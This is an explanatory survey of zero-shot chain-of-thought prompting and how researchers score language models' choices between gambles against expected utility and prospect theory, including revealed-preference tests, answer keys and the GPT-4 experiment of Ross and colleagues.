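# Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting and the economic rationality of language models

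## Step-by-step prompting and rational choice under risk

In zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks a language model to write out its reasoning (the "chain of thought") before it answers. The user adds a request such as "Let's think step by step" to the question and gives no worked examples, which is what "zero-shot" means. The technique dates from 2022, when it sharply raised models' scores on school mathematics.

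Researchers have also given language models the kind of choice that economists and psychologists have long given to people, such as a sure $45 against a 50% chance of $100. The answers can be judged by expected utility theory, the standard account in economics of rational choice under risk. The evidence is mixed on whether models choose more rationally when they reason first. An early test on GPT-4 found no substantial change, and other experiments have found both improvement and harm. This is partly because it is harder to define a rational choice than a correct sum, so it is necessary to explain the standard as well as the prompt.

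### The prompt

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, prompted the model twice for each question. The first prompt gave the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model continued with its reasoning. The second prompt repeated the first prompt and the model's reasoning, then added a phrase to elicit the answer, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" for arithmetic questions or "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is" for multiple-choice questions. They took the first number or capital letter that followed as the model's answer.

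Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of grade-school problems. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM made similar gains. These scores are now dated, but the limits of the method are still useful to know. The prompt made little difference on single-step problems and did not help small models. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, text-davinci-002 did slightly worse with reasoning (64.6%) than without (68.8%). When the model could not narrow down the options, it often named several, and the extraction rule took whichever letter came first. This problem is more serious in a choice between two gambles than in a quiz, because neither gamble need be wrong and an answer key can't reveal that the rule has misread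 the reply.

The wording also mattered. On MultiArith, the model scored 57.5% with "Let's think" alone, about 21 points below its score with the full sentence. It scored 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel." and 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!", both roughly what it scored with no added sentence.

Few-shot chain-of-thought prompting came before the zero-shot version. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight problems with worked solutions before the question for the model to imitate. Kojima and colleagues found that eight such examples gave 93.0% accuracy on MultiArith, compared with 78.7% for zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting. But the examples had to suit the task, and accuracy fell to 27.0% when commonsense examples preceded the arithmetic questions. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that for recent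 strong models, examples mainly set the format of the answer and do not improve the reasoning.

Distinguishing worked examples from a bare request to think step by step also matters for gambles. A worked example that multiplies each prize by its probability and picks the larger total shows the model which decision rule to use. The bare request does not specify a rule, so it better tests how a model chooses when it reasons before answering.

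Developers train reasoning models to produce long reasoning before the answer without being asked, so prompting them to think step by step adds less. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports only marginal gains from chain-of-thought prompting for models specialised in reasoning.

### Why the order of the reply matters

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each token from the text before it. Reasoning can therefore change an answer only if the model writes the reasoning first. If a reply opens with "Option B" and then explains why, the explanation cannot have influenced the choice.

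Wei and colleagues tested this by putting the reasoning in their examples after the answer. Accuracy on GSM8K dropped back to about what it was without any reasoning. They also had the model write a row of dots in place of the reasoning, to see whether the extra computation alone would help, and accuracy was about as low.

Reasoning that comes before an answer did not necessarily cause it, however. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that a model may settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning. The experimenters cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for the answer at that point. Once the answer stopped changing, the rest of the reasoning probably had no effect on it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or planted a mistake in it that implied the opposite answer, and concluded that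 models often commit to an answer before they reason. A model can therefore write a flawless comparison of two gambles that has no effect on which one it chooses.

Experimenters measure the prompt's effect against a direct answer, which the model gives with no reasoning written before it, and direct answers are also surprisingly hard to get. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 openly available models to give the final answer and show no working under any circumstances. The models still wrote more than 16 tokens a third of the time, and on mathematics, most of these longer replies in a judged sample contained a real step of reasoning. Writing the opening of the answer for the model and stopping it 16 tokens later was more reliable. Step-by-step prompting raised a commercial flagship model's score on competition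 mathematics by 16.0 points compared with these forced answers, but by only 2.7 points compared with direct answers that the researchers had merely requested.

Ariel and colleagues did not study gambles, but the same concern applies to them. If an experiment shows no effect of the prompt on risky choices, the model may have been reasoning both with and without the prompt.

### Expected value and expected utility

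A gamble, in this literature, is an option with stated outcomes and probabilities; papers also call it a lottery or a prospect. Its expected value is the sum of its money outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, that is

0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50.

A risk-neutral chooser values a gamble at exactly its expected value, and so prefers this one to a sure $45.

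Plenty of sensible people would take the $45. Expected utility theory makes room for them by replacing each outcome x with its utility u(x), a number for how much the outcome is worth to the chooser:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Suppose a chooser's utility is the square root of the money received. The gamble then has an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0 = 5. A sure $25 also has a utility of 5, so $25 is the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount the chooser finds exactly as good as the gamble. The chooser prefers any sure amount above $25 to the gamble, including the $45, which has a utility of about 6.7. The theory represents risk aversion with utility functions like this one, in which each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before.

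Both choosers are rational by the theory's own standard. The reason is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, which starts from four conditions on a chooser's preferences. In plain words, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), they are:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them.
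- Transitivity: a chooser who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, finds A at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same chance of the same third thing does not change which of them the chooser prefers.

Anyone whose preferences meet all four conditions behaves as if maximising the expectation of some utility function. The theorem fixes that function except for the choice of zero and unit, which is like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and puts no limit on its shape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* therefore calls decision theory a minimal account of rationality. It concerns whether a chooser's attitudes are consistent with one another and sets aside which things are worth wanting.

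Independence is the most consequential condition and the most disputed. In the running example, it links the choice between $45 and the gamble to a second choice that looks quite different. If each option has only a 20% chance of being played and otherwise pays nothing, the sure $45 becomes a 20% chance of $45, and the gamble becomes a 10% chance of $100. Independence requires anyone who preferred the sure $45 to prefer the 20% chance of $45 as well. The square-root chooser does (expected utilities of about 1.3 and 1.0), and the risk-neutral chooser prefers the gamble both times, with expected values of $9 and $10 in the second choice.

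Strictly, the outcomes in expected utility theory are a person's total wealth, not the winnings from a single bet. If the square-root chooser has $10,000 in savings, the certainty equivalent of the gamble rises from $25 to about $49.94, and the chooser now prefers the gamble to the $45. Stakes this small justify little caution in someone with ordinary savings and a smooth utility function. The economist Matthew Rabin proved a general version of this point. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, a person who at every level of wealth would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large.

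This gives some support to researchers who treat risk neutrality as the right answer for small bets. It does not establish that risk neutrality is right for a language model, which has no savings unless the prompt supplies some. The model's utility function, if it has one, could start from zero wealth.

### Prospect theory and human choices

People's choices depart from expected utility theory, and the best-known description of how they choose is prospect theory, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, usually their current situation, and treat stated probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. Many studies of language models use its equations.

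Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated the equations from the choices of 25 graduate students. A computer showed each student a gamble beside seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount in turn. A second set of seven, spaced around the point where the student had switched, narrowed the range. The certainty equivalent was the midpoint between the lowest sure amount that the student accepted and the highest that the student rejected. The students never had to name a price; the price came out of their choices. For gambles with $100 at stake and nothing otherwise, the medians were:

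| Chance of the $100 outcome | Expected value | Certainty equivalent, winning $100 | Certainty equivalent, losing $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | ±$5 | $14 | −$8 |
| 25% | ±$25 | $25 | −$23.50 |
| 50% | ±$50 | $36 | −$42 |
| 75% | ±$75 | $52 | −$63 |
| 95% | ±$95 | $78 | −$84 |

The typical student would have taken the sure $45, since the gamble was worth only $36 to them. That choice is cautious, but the students also overvalued small chances of winning and took risks to avoid a probable loss. To them, a sure loss of $42 was as bad as an even chance of losing $100.

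The model accounts for this with two functions. The value function converts money into subjective value:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses.

The exponents α and β make each further dollar count for less, and λ is the coefficient of loss aversion, the extra weight on a loss. The weighting function converts a stated probability p into a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

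with a separate parameter δ in place of γ for losses. A gamble with a single prize x is worth w(p) × v(x). With several prizes, the function applies to the chance of doing at least as well as a given prize, and each prize gets the difference that it makes to that weight.

The median estimates were α = β = 0.88, λ = 2.25, γ = 0.61 and δ = 0.69. With these values, a 5% chance of winning gets a weight of about 0.13, a 50% chance about 0.42 and a 95% chance about 0.79. The predicted certainty equivalent of a 50% chance of $100 is about $37, close to the $36 implied by the students' choices. When all five parameters equal 1, the theory reduces to expected value, so each parameter measures one kind of departure from risk neutrality. This is why researchers like to fit the theory to language models.

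The most quoted figure for loss aversion, 2.25, has held up fairly well. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, so a loss counts about twice as much as an equal gain.

Expected utility theory allows for the diminishing value of money, as the square-root chooser shows, but it conflicts with probability weighting. A chooser with the 1992 median parameters takes the sure $45 over the 50% chance of $100. Offered a 20% chance of $45 or a 10% chance of $100, the same chooser switches to the $100, because the weighting function inflates the smaller probability more. Under expected utility theory, no utility function can produce both choices. Loss aversion poses a different problem because it depends on the reference point, so describing the same final sums as gains or as losses can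 change the choice.

Of the 156 money managers Tversky and Kahneman tested, 53% also chose in a pattern that violates independence. Some philosophers conclude that rationality does not require independence. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, for example, allows a rational person to give extra weight to a gamble's worse outcomes, beyond any effect of the diminishing value of money. Critics object, among other things, that such a person may make plans and then fail to carry them out. The dispute is unresolved, and those who side with Buchak will regard some of the "irrational" choices in experiments on language models as rational.

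### What "more rational" can mean

Suppose a model must choose between a sure $45 and a 50% chance of $100. When it answers directly, it takes the $45. When asked to think step by step, it writes that half of $100 is $50, which is more than $45, and takes the gamble. Whether it has become more rational depends on what, if anything, went wrong when it answered directly.

The model may have miscalculated. If it was trying to compare expected values and put the gamble's at $40, it made a mistake that writing out the multiplication corrects. The 2022 results on word problems would lead one to expect this kind of improvement, which can be checked against a correct answer.

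Or the model may have been cautious, with preferences like those of the square-root chooser. In that case, the reasoning replaced one decision rule allowed by the four axioms with another and brought the choice closer to risk neutrality. Many experiments would count this as an improvement because they score a choice by whether it has the higher expected value, but under the axioms the new choice is no more rational than the old one.

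The axioms concern whether many choices are consistent with one another, which a single choice of this sort cannot show. A model that chooses $45 over the gamble in one trial and the gamble over $60 in the next has no stable certainty equivalent, and no utility function that rises with money can explain both choices. Human consistency is a low standard of comparison. When the 1992 students valued the same gambles again in a later session, the two sets of certainty equivalents had an average correlation of only 0.55.

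A prompt can move a model's choices towards risk neutrality while making them less consistent. For example, a model that always prefers the sure $45 to the gamble, and would accept any sure amount above $25, is consistent. Suppose the prompt leads it to calculate expected values in six trials out of ten but leaves it cautious in the other four. Its arithmetic is correct throughout and its average choice is closer to risk neutrality, but it no longer has a consistent preference between the two options.

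## How a model's choices are scored against expected utility

Whether a change like that counts as an improvement depends on how the experimenter scores the model's choices. Researchers mainly use four methods: they estimate what gambles are worth to the model, check its choices for contradictions, mark them against an answer key, or measure how far they differ from those of a risk-neutral chooser. A high score means something different under each method, so two careful studies of the same prompt can reach opposite conclusions.

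### Switching points and fitted parameters

The quickest way to get a model's certainty equivalent is to ask the model for it. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) asked Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, for its certainty equivalents for gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100. They also had it make 3,000 choices between pairs of such gambles, which showed its preferences in finer gradations than the stated amounts did.

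Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, inferred a model's certainty equivalent for each gamble from its choices, as Tversky and Kahneman had done with their students. One gamble was a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of losing $50. The prompt stated its expected value, −$95, and listed seven sure losses from $50 to $100. The model wrote "accept" or "reject" beside each sure loss, and the certainty equivalent lies where the answers switch.

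The spacing of the sure losses on the list limits how precisely it can measure a certainty equivalent. A risk-neutral chooser would accept the sixth sure loss, $82.29, and reject the seventh, $100. The midpoint is about $91, so a chooser whose certainty equivalent is −$95 would appear to have one of about −$91. Tversky and Kahneman's second, finer list reduced this error.

Some lists have no single switching point because the model's choices contradict each other, for example when it accepts a sure loss of $70 but rejects one of $56. Ross and colleagues analysed a model only if more than 80% of its lists were free of such contradictions. Of nine models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo qualified.

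A single certainty equivalent can have more than one explanation. If the model values a 50% chance of $100 at $25, its utility may be the square root of money, or it may value money linearly and treat a 50% chance as if it were 25%. Researchers therefore collect certainty equivalents for many gambles, with different prizes and probabilities, and search for the prospect-theory parameters that best reproduce them.

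Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024) also used switching points in *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, but their lists compare one gamble with another, which gives a range for each parameter but no certainty equivalent. In the first list, option A is always a 30% chance of $20 and a 70% chance of $5. Option B has a 90% chance of paying $2 and a 10% chance of paying a larger prize, which rises from $34 in row 1 to $850 in row 14. The model replies with the number of the last row in which it would choose option A. The prompt rules out explanations, so these are direct answers.

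Option A has an expected value of $9.50. Option B's is higher once the prize exceeds $77, so a risk-neutral chooser takes A through row 7, where the prize is $75, and B from row 8. The square-root chooser from the previous section needs a prize of about $267 to prefer B, so it takes A through row 11.

Each switch gives two inequalities: the parameters must make A the better option in row 11 and the worse one in row 12. For a gamble that pays x with probability p and otherwise a smaller positive amount y, Jia and colleagues use the value

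v(y) + w(p) × (v(x) − v(y)), with v(x) = x^(1−σ) and w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α).

Here σ measures risk aversion and α measures probability weighting (in the 1992 equations, α was the exponent for gains). The second list has higher chances of the larger prize, and the square-root chooser switches after row 6. If α is 1, the two switch points put σ between about 0.47 and 0.53, a range that contains the true value of 0.5. In practice α is also unknown, so Jia and colleagues searched for ranges of both parameters that satisfied all the inequalities and took the midpoints. A third list, which mixes wins and losses, gave a range for the loss-aversion coefficient λ.

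They ran the lists 300 times on each of three models. The averages were:

| | σ (risk-neutral: 0) | α (no distortion: 1) | λ (no loss aversion: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 1.18 | 1.48 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.31 | 0.76 | 6.32 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.50 | 0.88 | 2.33 |
| Human sample | 0.48 | 0.69 | 3.47 |

All three models were risk-averse. GPT-4 Turbo was the most cautious about gains and the least loss-averse, and it underweighted small probabilities, which people usually overweight. The estimate of Claude's loss aversion is less reliable than it looks because it comes from a single list of seven rows.

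The format also hides inconsistency, because a model that gives only one row number cannot make inconsistent choices within a list, and the prompt did not allow it to choose the same option in every row.

Parameter estimates depend on the equations fitted as well as on the choices. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) fitted two versions of prospect theory to the choices of the same 360 people. In one version, the exponent of the value function was 0.04, which implies extreme risk aversion. In the other it was 0.87, close to risk neutrality, and much of the same behaviour was explained by near-random choice among losses. The two versions fitted about equally well. A prompt that appears to change a model's risk aversion may therefore have changed how random its choices are instead.

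### Budgets and contradictions

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, used a test from consumer economics that assumes no particular utility function. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 100 points to divide between two assets, only one of which would pay out, each with an equal chance. The model made 25 such decisions, with prices that changed from task to task.

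Suppose asset A costs 1 point a unit and asset B costs 2, and the model spends its 100 points on 20 units of A and 40 of B. In the next task the prices are reversed, and it spends its 100 points on 40 units of A and 20 of B. Each time, the other bundle would have cost only 80 points. The first choice implies that the bundle with 20 of A and 40 of B is better, and the second implies the opposite, so no utility function that rises with money can produce both.

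The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out such contradictions, including those that arise from a chain of choices. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices satisfy the axiom exactly when some continuous, increasing and concave utility function could have produced them.

Researchers usually report Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, which runs from 0 to 1, because a pass-or-fail test would treat small and large violations alike. They count a bundle as rejected only if it cost no more than a fraction e of the budget, and the index is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. In the example, the index is 0.8 because the assets are equally likely to pay, which makes the two bundles the same gamble, and the model could have bought that gamble for 80% of what it spent. An index of 1 normally means that there are no contradictions, but *Revealed Rationality* (2026)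 points out an exception that can arise when a rejected bundle costs exactly the whole budget.

Chen and colleagues ran the 25 tasks 100 times with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its choices contained no contradiction in 95 of the runs, and its average index was 0.998, compared with 0.980 for people given the same tasks. The test could detect careless choices, since 99.9% of simulated participants who divided their points at random violated the axiom.

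Small changes to the presentation lowered the model's scores substantially. The original prompt gave prices in the form "1 point = X units". When Chen and colleagues wrote "Y points = 1 unit" instead, with the same budgets, the average index fell to 0.901. When they offered 11 ready-made bundles instead of letting the model divide the points freely, it fell to 0.843. People's scores also fell, but by less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such tests of language models as sensitive to the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices.

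A model can also get a perfect index of 1 through position bias alone, by spending all its points on asset A whatever the prices. Chen and colleagues therefore checked whether the model bought less of an asset as its relative price rose. The rank correlation between relative price and relative quantity was −0.984 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and −0.826 for people, where −1 is a perfect response. With the reworded prices, the model's correlation was −0.053, so it hardly responded to prices.

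The test also misses some departures from expected utility. By Afriat's theorem, choices that pass it maximize some utility function over bundles, but that function need not be an expected utility. A chooser who always gives the better outcome 60% of the weight, when its probability is 50%, violates the independence axiom and still gets a perfect index. The human participants' choices were similar, implying a weight of 0.618 on the better outcome, compared with 0.508 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model's fitted utility function was money raised to the power 0.488, so on this test the model behaved very much like the square-root chooser.

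### Answer keys

A simpler method is to write questions with one correct answer each and count how many the model gets right. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark of 24,500 multiple-choice questions on 49 elements of economic rationality, from arithmetic to game theory. It reports the share of correct answers and a version adjusted for guessing. On questions with two options, 80% correct becomes (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6.

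Raman and colleagues' answer key follows the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms where these settle the answer. Where they don't, it assumes that utility is linear in money, so the risk-neutral choice is correct. They say they chose this assumption as a simple reference point and do not think it right for every circumstance. Such a key marks the sure $45 wrong whether the model miscalculated or was cautious. For the same reason, the higher scores they found when models explained their reasoning could reflect better calculation or less caution.

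*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) uses a different answer key for a pair of questions that Kahneman and Tversky devised in 1979. In the first, you have received $1,000 on top of whatever you own, and you choose between a sure gain of $500 and a 50% chance of gaining $1,000. In the second, you have received $2,000, and you choose between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000.

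Most people take the sure gain in the first question and the gamble in the second, even though both questions offer the same final sums. In each, the sure option leaves you $1,500 better off, and the gamble leaves you either $1,000 or $2,000 better off, with equal chances. If utility depends only on final wealth, anyone who strictly prefers the sure option in one question must prefer it in the other, whatever the shape of the utility function. According to prospect theory, people switch because they treat the initial payment as already theirs and judge the options as gains or losses from that reference point.

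Bini and colleagues put both questions in one prompt and told the model to treat them separately. For each question, the model gave its choice, a confidence level, a brief explanation and whether its thinking was more intuitive or more analytical. The choice came first, so the explanation could not have influenced it. They classified a reply as rational if it took the sure option both times, as human-like if it took the sure gain but gambled on the loss, and as "other" in all remaining cases. Three of their four largest models gave the human-like reply every time.

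This key assumes a concave utility function, such as the square root, although the axioms do not require one. A chooser who likes risk and gambles both times is consistent, but its answers count as "other". A risk-neutral chooser is indifferent, because both options have an expected value of $1,500, and may answer in any way. If it tossed a coin for each question, a quarter of its replies would count as rational and another quarter as human-like. Under STEER's key for gambles, the risk-neutral chooser is ideal, but it would then do badly on a question where Bini and colleagues expect a rational agent to score full marks.

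### Distance from a risk-neutral chooser

Ge and colleagues compared models with an expected-payoff maximiser, which they call *economicus*. They started from three pairs of gambles and varied the order of the options, the framing as gains or losses, the kind of explanation they requested, and whether the model saw the probabilities or a record of past outcomes. For each version, they recorded how often the model chose one particular gamble, whereas *economicus* chooses it either always or never.

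The mean squared error between the two is

MSE = (1/n) × Σ (pₘ − pₑ)²,

where n is the number of versions, pₘ is the fraction of replies in which the model chose that gamble, and pₑ is 1 or 0. A score of zero means that the model always made the risk-neutral choice.

Ge and colleagues relied mainly on the Pearson correlation, which measures whether the model's choice rates rise and fall with those of the expected-payoff maximiser. Mean squared error can give a quite different impression. For example, a model that chooses the gamble with the higher expected value 60% of the time in every version has a correlation of 1 with the maximiser, despite getting 40% of its choices wrong. Its mean squared error is 0.16, compared with 0.25 for a model that always answers at random.

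The score also depends on which gambles are used. People in the same study had a correlation of only 0.14 with the expected-payoff maximiser, which Ge and colleagues suggest is because they selected gambles where people's choices differ most from the maximiser's. A low correlation on three such pairs does not show that a chooser would do badly on ordinary pairs.

Even the separate measure of consistency between gains and losses assumes risk neutrality. A model gets full marks if it reverses its choice when gains become losses, as a risk-neutral chooser does when every sum changes sign. A model that picks the safer gamble both times gets zero, although a concave utility function can easily produce that pattern. This does not conflict with Kahneman and Tversky's paired problem, where the initial payments make the final sums the same in both versions, because changing only the signs makes the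 final sums different.

### Repeated sampling, familiar problems and imaginary money

All four methods have to account for randomness in the model's replies. Temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most probable one. At 0 the model gives nearly the same reply every time, and its replies vary more as the temperature rises. Raman and colleagues used 0, Bini and colleagues 0.5, and Ge and colleagues 1. Chen and colleagues tried 0, 0.5 and 1 and found no significant change in the consistency index. At 1, however, nearly 10% of replies contained no usable answer, and the fitted preferences varied more from run to run.

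Researchers estimate a choice rate by asking a model the same question many times. Ge and colleagues asked each question ten times and report that asking fifty times made little difference to their overall results. But ten replies give an imprecise estimate for any single question. If a model's true rate is 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points, so a change from five gambles in ten to seven could easily be chance. With 100 replies, as in Bini and colleagues' experiment, the standard error is 5 points. Researchers who can read a model's internal scores for the option labels may not need to sample at all, as *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows.

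Collecting more replies to one question does not make up for having few questions. A hundred replies to the paired problem give a precise estimate of how a model answers that problem, but not others. It is also unclear whether the replies represent many people or one. Bini and colleagues treat each call to the model as a separate participant, and Jia and colleagues do much the same. On that view, a model that gambles in 60% of its replies resembles a population in which 60% of people prefer the gamble. The replies could equally represent a single chooser whose choices vary. Expected utility theory allows different people to have different preferences, but it does not allow one person to switch between the same options unless they are exactly equal in value.

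Excluding unusable replies can bias a comparison of prompts. Ge and colleagues limited replies to 1,024 tokens and calculated choice rates from the valid ones. A model that reasons at length may reach such a limit before it names an option. If this happens more often on hard questions, a step-by-step prompt could appear to help only because those questions drop out of the average.

Another weakness of Kahneman and Tversky's problems is that they are famous. A model's training data may include the paired problem, the usual human answer and the textbook explanation of what is wrong with that answer. Ge and colleagues altered their gambles for this reason. Ross and colleagues also changed the wording of the original experiments, but still could not rule out that models were repeating their training data. Step-by-step reasoning makes this repetition harder to detect because a memorized explanation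 looks the same as a new one.

Finally, the bets are hypothetical, so the model never receives the $500. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a model would act as it says it would. Much of the research on people also uses imaginary money, but those people have made real decisions about money. A model's answer to a hypothetical bet is good evidence of how it will answer similar questions, but weaker evidence of what it would do with a real account.

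### One cautious chooser under all four methods

The square-root chooser satisfies all four axioms, so it is a useful check on the scoring. Suppose it starts with no wealth and must choose between a 50% chance of $100 and each of eight sure amounts: $10, $20, $30, $40, $60, $70, $80 and $90. It chooses the gamble over $10 or $20 and takes the sure amount in the other six cases.

Suppose a model maximizes expected utility, and its utility is the square root of the dollar amount. Its switching point lies between $20 and $30, and the midpoint, $25, is its true certainty equivalent. Its choices on Chen and colleagues' budgets are all consistent, so its index is 1. In the paired problem it takes the sure option both times, because the square root of 1,500 (38.7) is more than the average of the square roots of 1,000 and 2,000 (38.2). Bini and colleagues would count every reply as rational.

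The cautious chooser scores worse when the answer key assumes linear utility. A risk-neutral agent would also choose the gamble over $30 and $40, so the cautious chooser gets six of the eight answers right. Its mean squared error from the expected-payoff maximiser's choices is 0.25, the same as for a model that always answers at random, and its correlation with those choices is 0.58.

Now suppose that a step-by-step prompt leads it to compare expected values in six runs out of ten and leaves it cautious in the other four, as in the example at the end of the previous section. When expected values are equal, it tosses a coin. The scores become:

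| Measure | Always cautious | Expected values in six runs of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalent of a 50% chance of $100 | $25 | $50 or $25, average $40 |
| Consistency index (maximum 1) | 1 | can fall below 1 |
| Correct under a linear key | 75% | 90% |
| Rational in the paired problem, concave key | 100% | 55% |
| Mean squared error from the expected-payoff maximiser | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Correlation with the expected-payoff maximiser | 0.58 | 0.94 |

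The consistency index can fall if the chooser changes its rule between budget tasks. Suppose it has 100 points to spend in each task. In the first, asset A costs 1 point per unit and asset B costs 4, and the chooser cautiously buys 80 units of A and 5 of B. In a later task, the prices are 1.1 and 1.2, and it maximizes expected value by buying only A, about 91 units. The second bundle would have cost about 91 points in the first task, and the first bundle would have cost 94 in the second, so the chooser could have afforded either bundle in both tasks. This pair of choices alone lowers the index to 0.94.

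The prompt therefore raised the score under the linear key and brought the choices much closer to those of an expected-payoff maximiser, but it lowered the score under the concave key and possibly the consistency index. The average certainty equivalent of $40 is also misleading, because the chooser never valued the gamble at $40 in any run. A utility function fitted to that average would describe a moderately cautious chooser, when the replies came from two rules, one very cautious and one risk-neutral.

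## The GPT-4 experiment that found no substantial change

In an early and direct test of prompting, Ross and colleagues used switching points to fit prospect theory to GPT-4's choices. They then added a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt and saw no substantial change towards more rational behaviour. Ge and colleagues cite the work among several conflicting accounts of how rational language models are. The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experiment left little for reasoning to improve, its lists of sure amounts were too coarse to detect some changes, and GPT-4 may not have reasoned before it chose.

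### Nine models and 56 gambles

The gambling game was one of three that Ross and colleagues gave to nine models. The other two concerned dividing money with another player and waiting for a later payment. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo; Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro; Anthropic's Claude 2.1; three sizes of Meta's Llama 2; and Mistral 7B Instruct.

The game had 56 gambles, as did the main set in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, which had 28 with gains and 28 with losses. For each gamble, the model accepted or rejected each amount in a list of seven sure amounts. The experimenters ran each list 100 times at temperature 1, for a total of 5,600 lists and 39,200 choices per model.

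Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed the competence test, which required more than 80% of a model's lists to be free of contradictions. The rule for the 1992 students was more lenient. When a student gave an inconsistent answer, the computer rejected it and showed the problem again, whereas the models had no second attempt.

The exclusions also limit the test of the prompt. Writing out a comparison might expose a contradiction within a list, so step-by-step reasoning had the most potential to help the seven models that failed. But Ross and colleagues tried their prompts only on GPT-4, which seldom made this mistake.

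### How GPT-4 chose without the prompt

For gains, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, unlike people, did not distort probabilities. Both treated a 10% chance as a 10% chance, and both were less risk-averse than people.

GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo treated losses differently. GPT-4 was risk-averse, which prospect theory represents with an exponent β above 1. With β at 1.1, for example, and undistorted probabilities, a 50% chance of losing $100 is as bad as a sure loss of about $53. The 1992 students were risk-seeking and judged the same gamble to be as bad as a sure loss of $42. GPT-4 Turbo was also risk-seeking with losses, but it distorted their probabilities more than people do. It was also less reliable than GPT-4. Ross and colleagues report that it sometimes departed from its stated strategy and made riskier choices than usual. The fitted equations explained 99% of the variation in GPT-4's certainty equivalents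 and 92% in GPT-4 Turbo's.

Ross and colleagues treat risk neutrality as rational, but by the standard of the four axioms, GPT-4's baseline choices may have needed little correction. GPT-4's choices looked more consistent with a concave utility function than the students' choices did.

The estimates of loss aversion are less certain than the other estimates. In a choice between a sure loss and a gamble with only losses, the coefficient λ multiplies both options and cancels out. It can be estimated only from mixed gambles, which offer both a possible gain and a possible loss. Tversky and Kahneman therefore added separate problems, such as asking how large a prize people would need to accept an even chance of losing $100 (the median answer was $202). Ross and colleagues say they also used mixed gambles but don't say how many.

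Two accounts of this research also disagree about loss aversion. In the May thesis *Examining LLMs in Economic Settings*, Ross (2024) found that models were generally more loss-averse and less risk-averse than people. In the paper that followed in August, Ross and colleagues describe the models' loss aversion as weaker than people's and their risk aversion as similar. This disagreement makes loss aversion a poor baseline for measuring a prompt's effect.

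### What the prompts changed

For each new prompt, Ross and colleagues sampled GPT-4 ten times per gamble and compared the fitted curves with the original ones.

The experiment began with direct instructions telling GPT-4 to seek risk or loss, to be averse to it, or not to be averse to it. GPT-4 did not follow these reliably. When it was told to be averse, its value function for gains shifted slightly. Removing risk aversion should have made the curve for losses more convex, but it became more concave, which means more caution.

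The researchers then used zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting to try to elicit more rational behaviour from GPT-4. They report, in one sentence and one plot, that this did not make its behaviour substantially more rational.

They then gave GPT-4 worked examples. One version showed a gamble with losses to illustrate loss aversion, and another showed a gamble with gains to illustrate risk aversion. They shuffled the seven sure amounts so that the model could not copy the pattern of answers. A single example made GPT-4 more averse to risk or loss, as intended, which the plain instruction had not done. When the prompt included one example of each kind, GPT-4 mixed up the lessons about gains and losses, and the shift was weaker or disappeared.

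The single example helps check the null result because it shows that ten replies per gamble were enough to detect at least one change in GPT-4's choices. But the example supplied the decision rule, and that rule led away from risk neutrality. The comparison doesn't show that ten replies would have been enough to detect a smaller shift toward risk neutrality.

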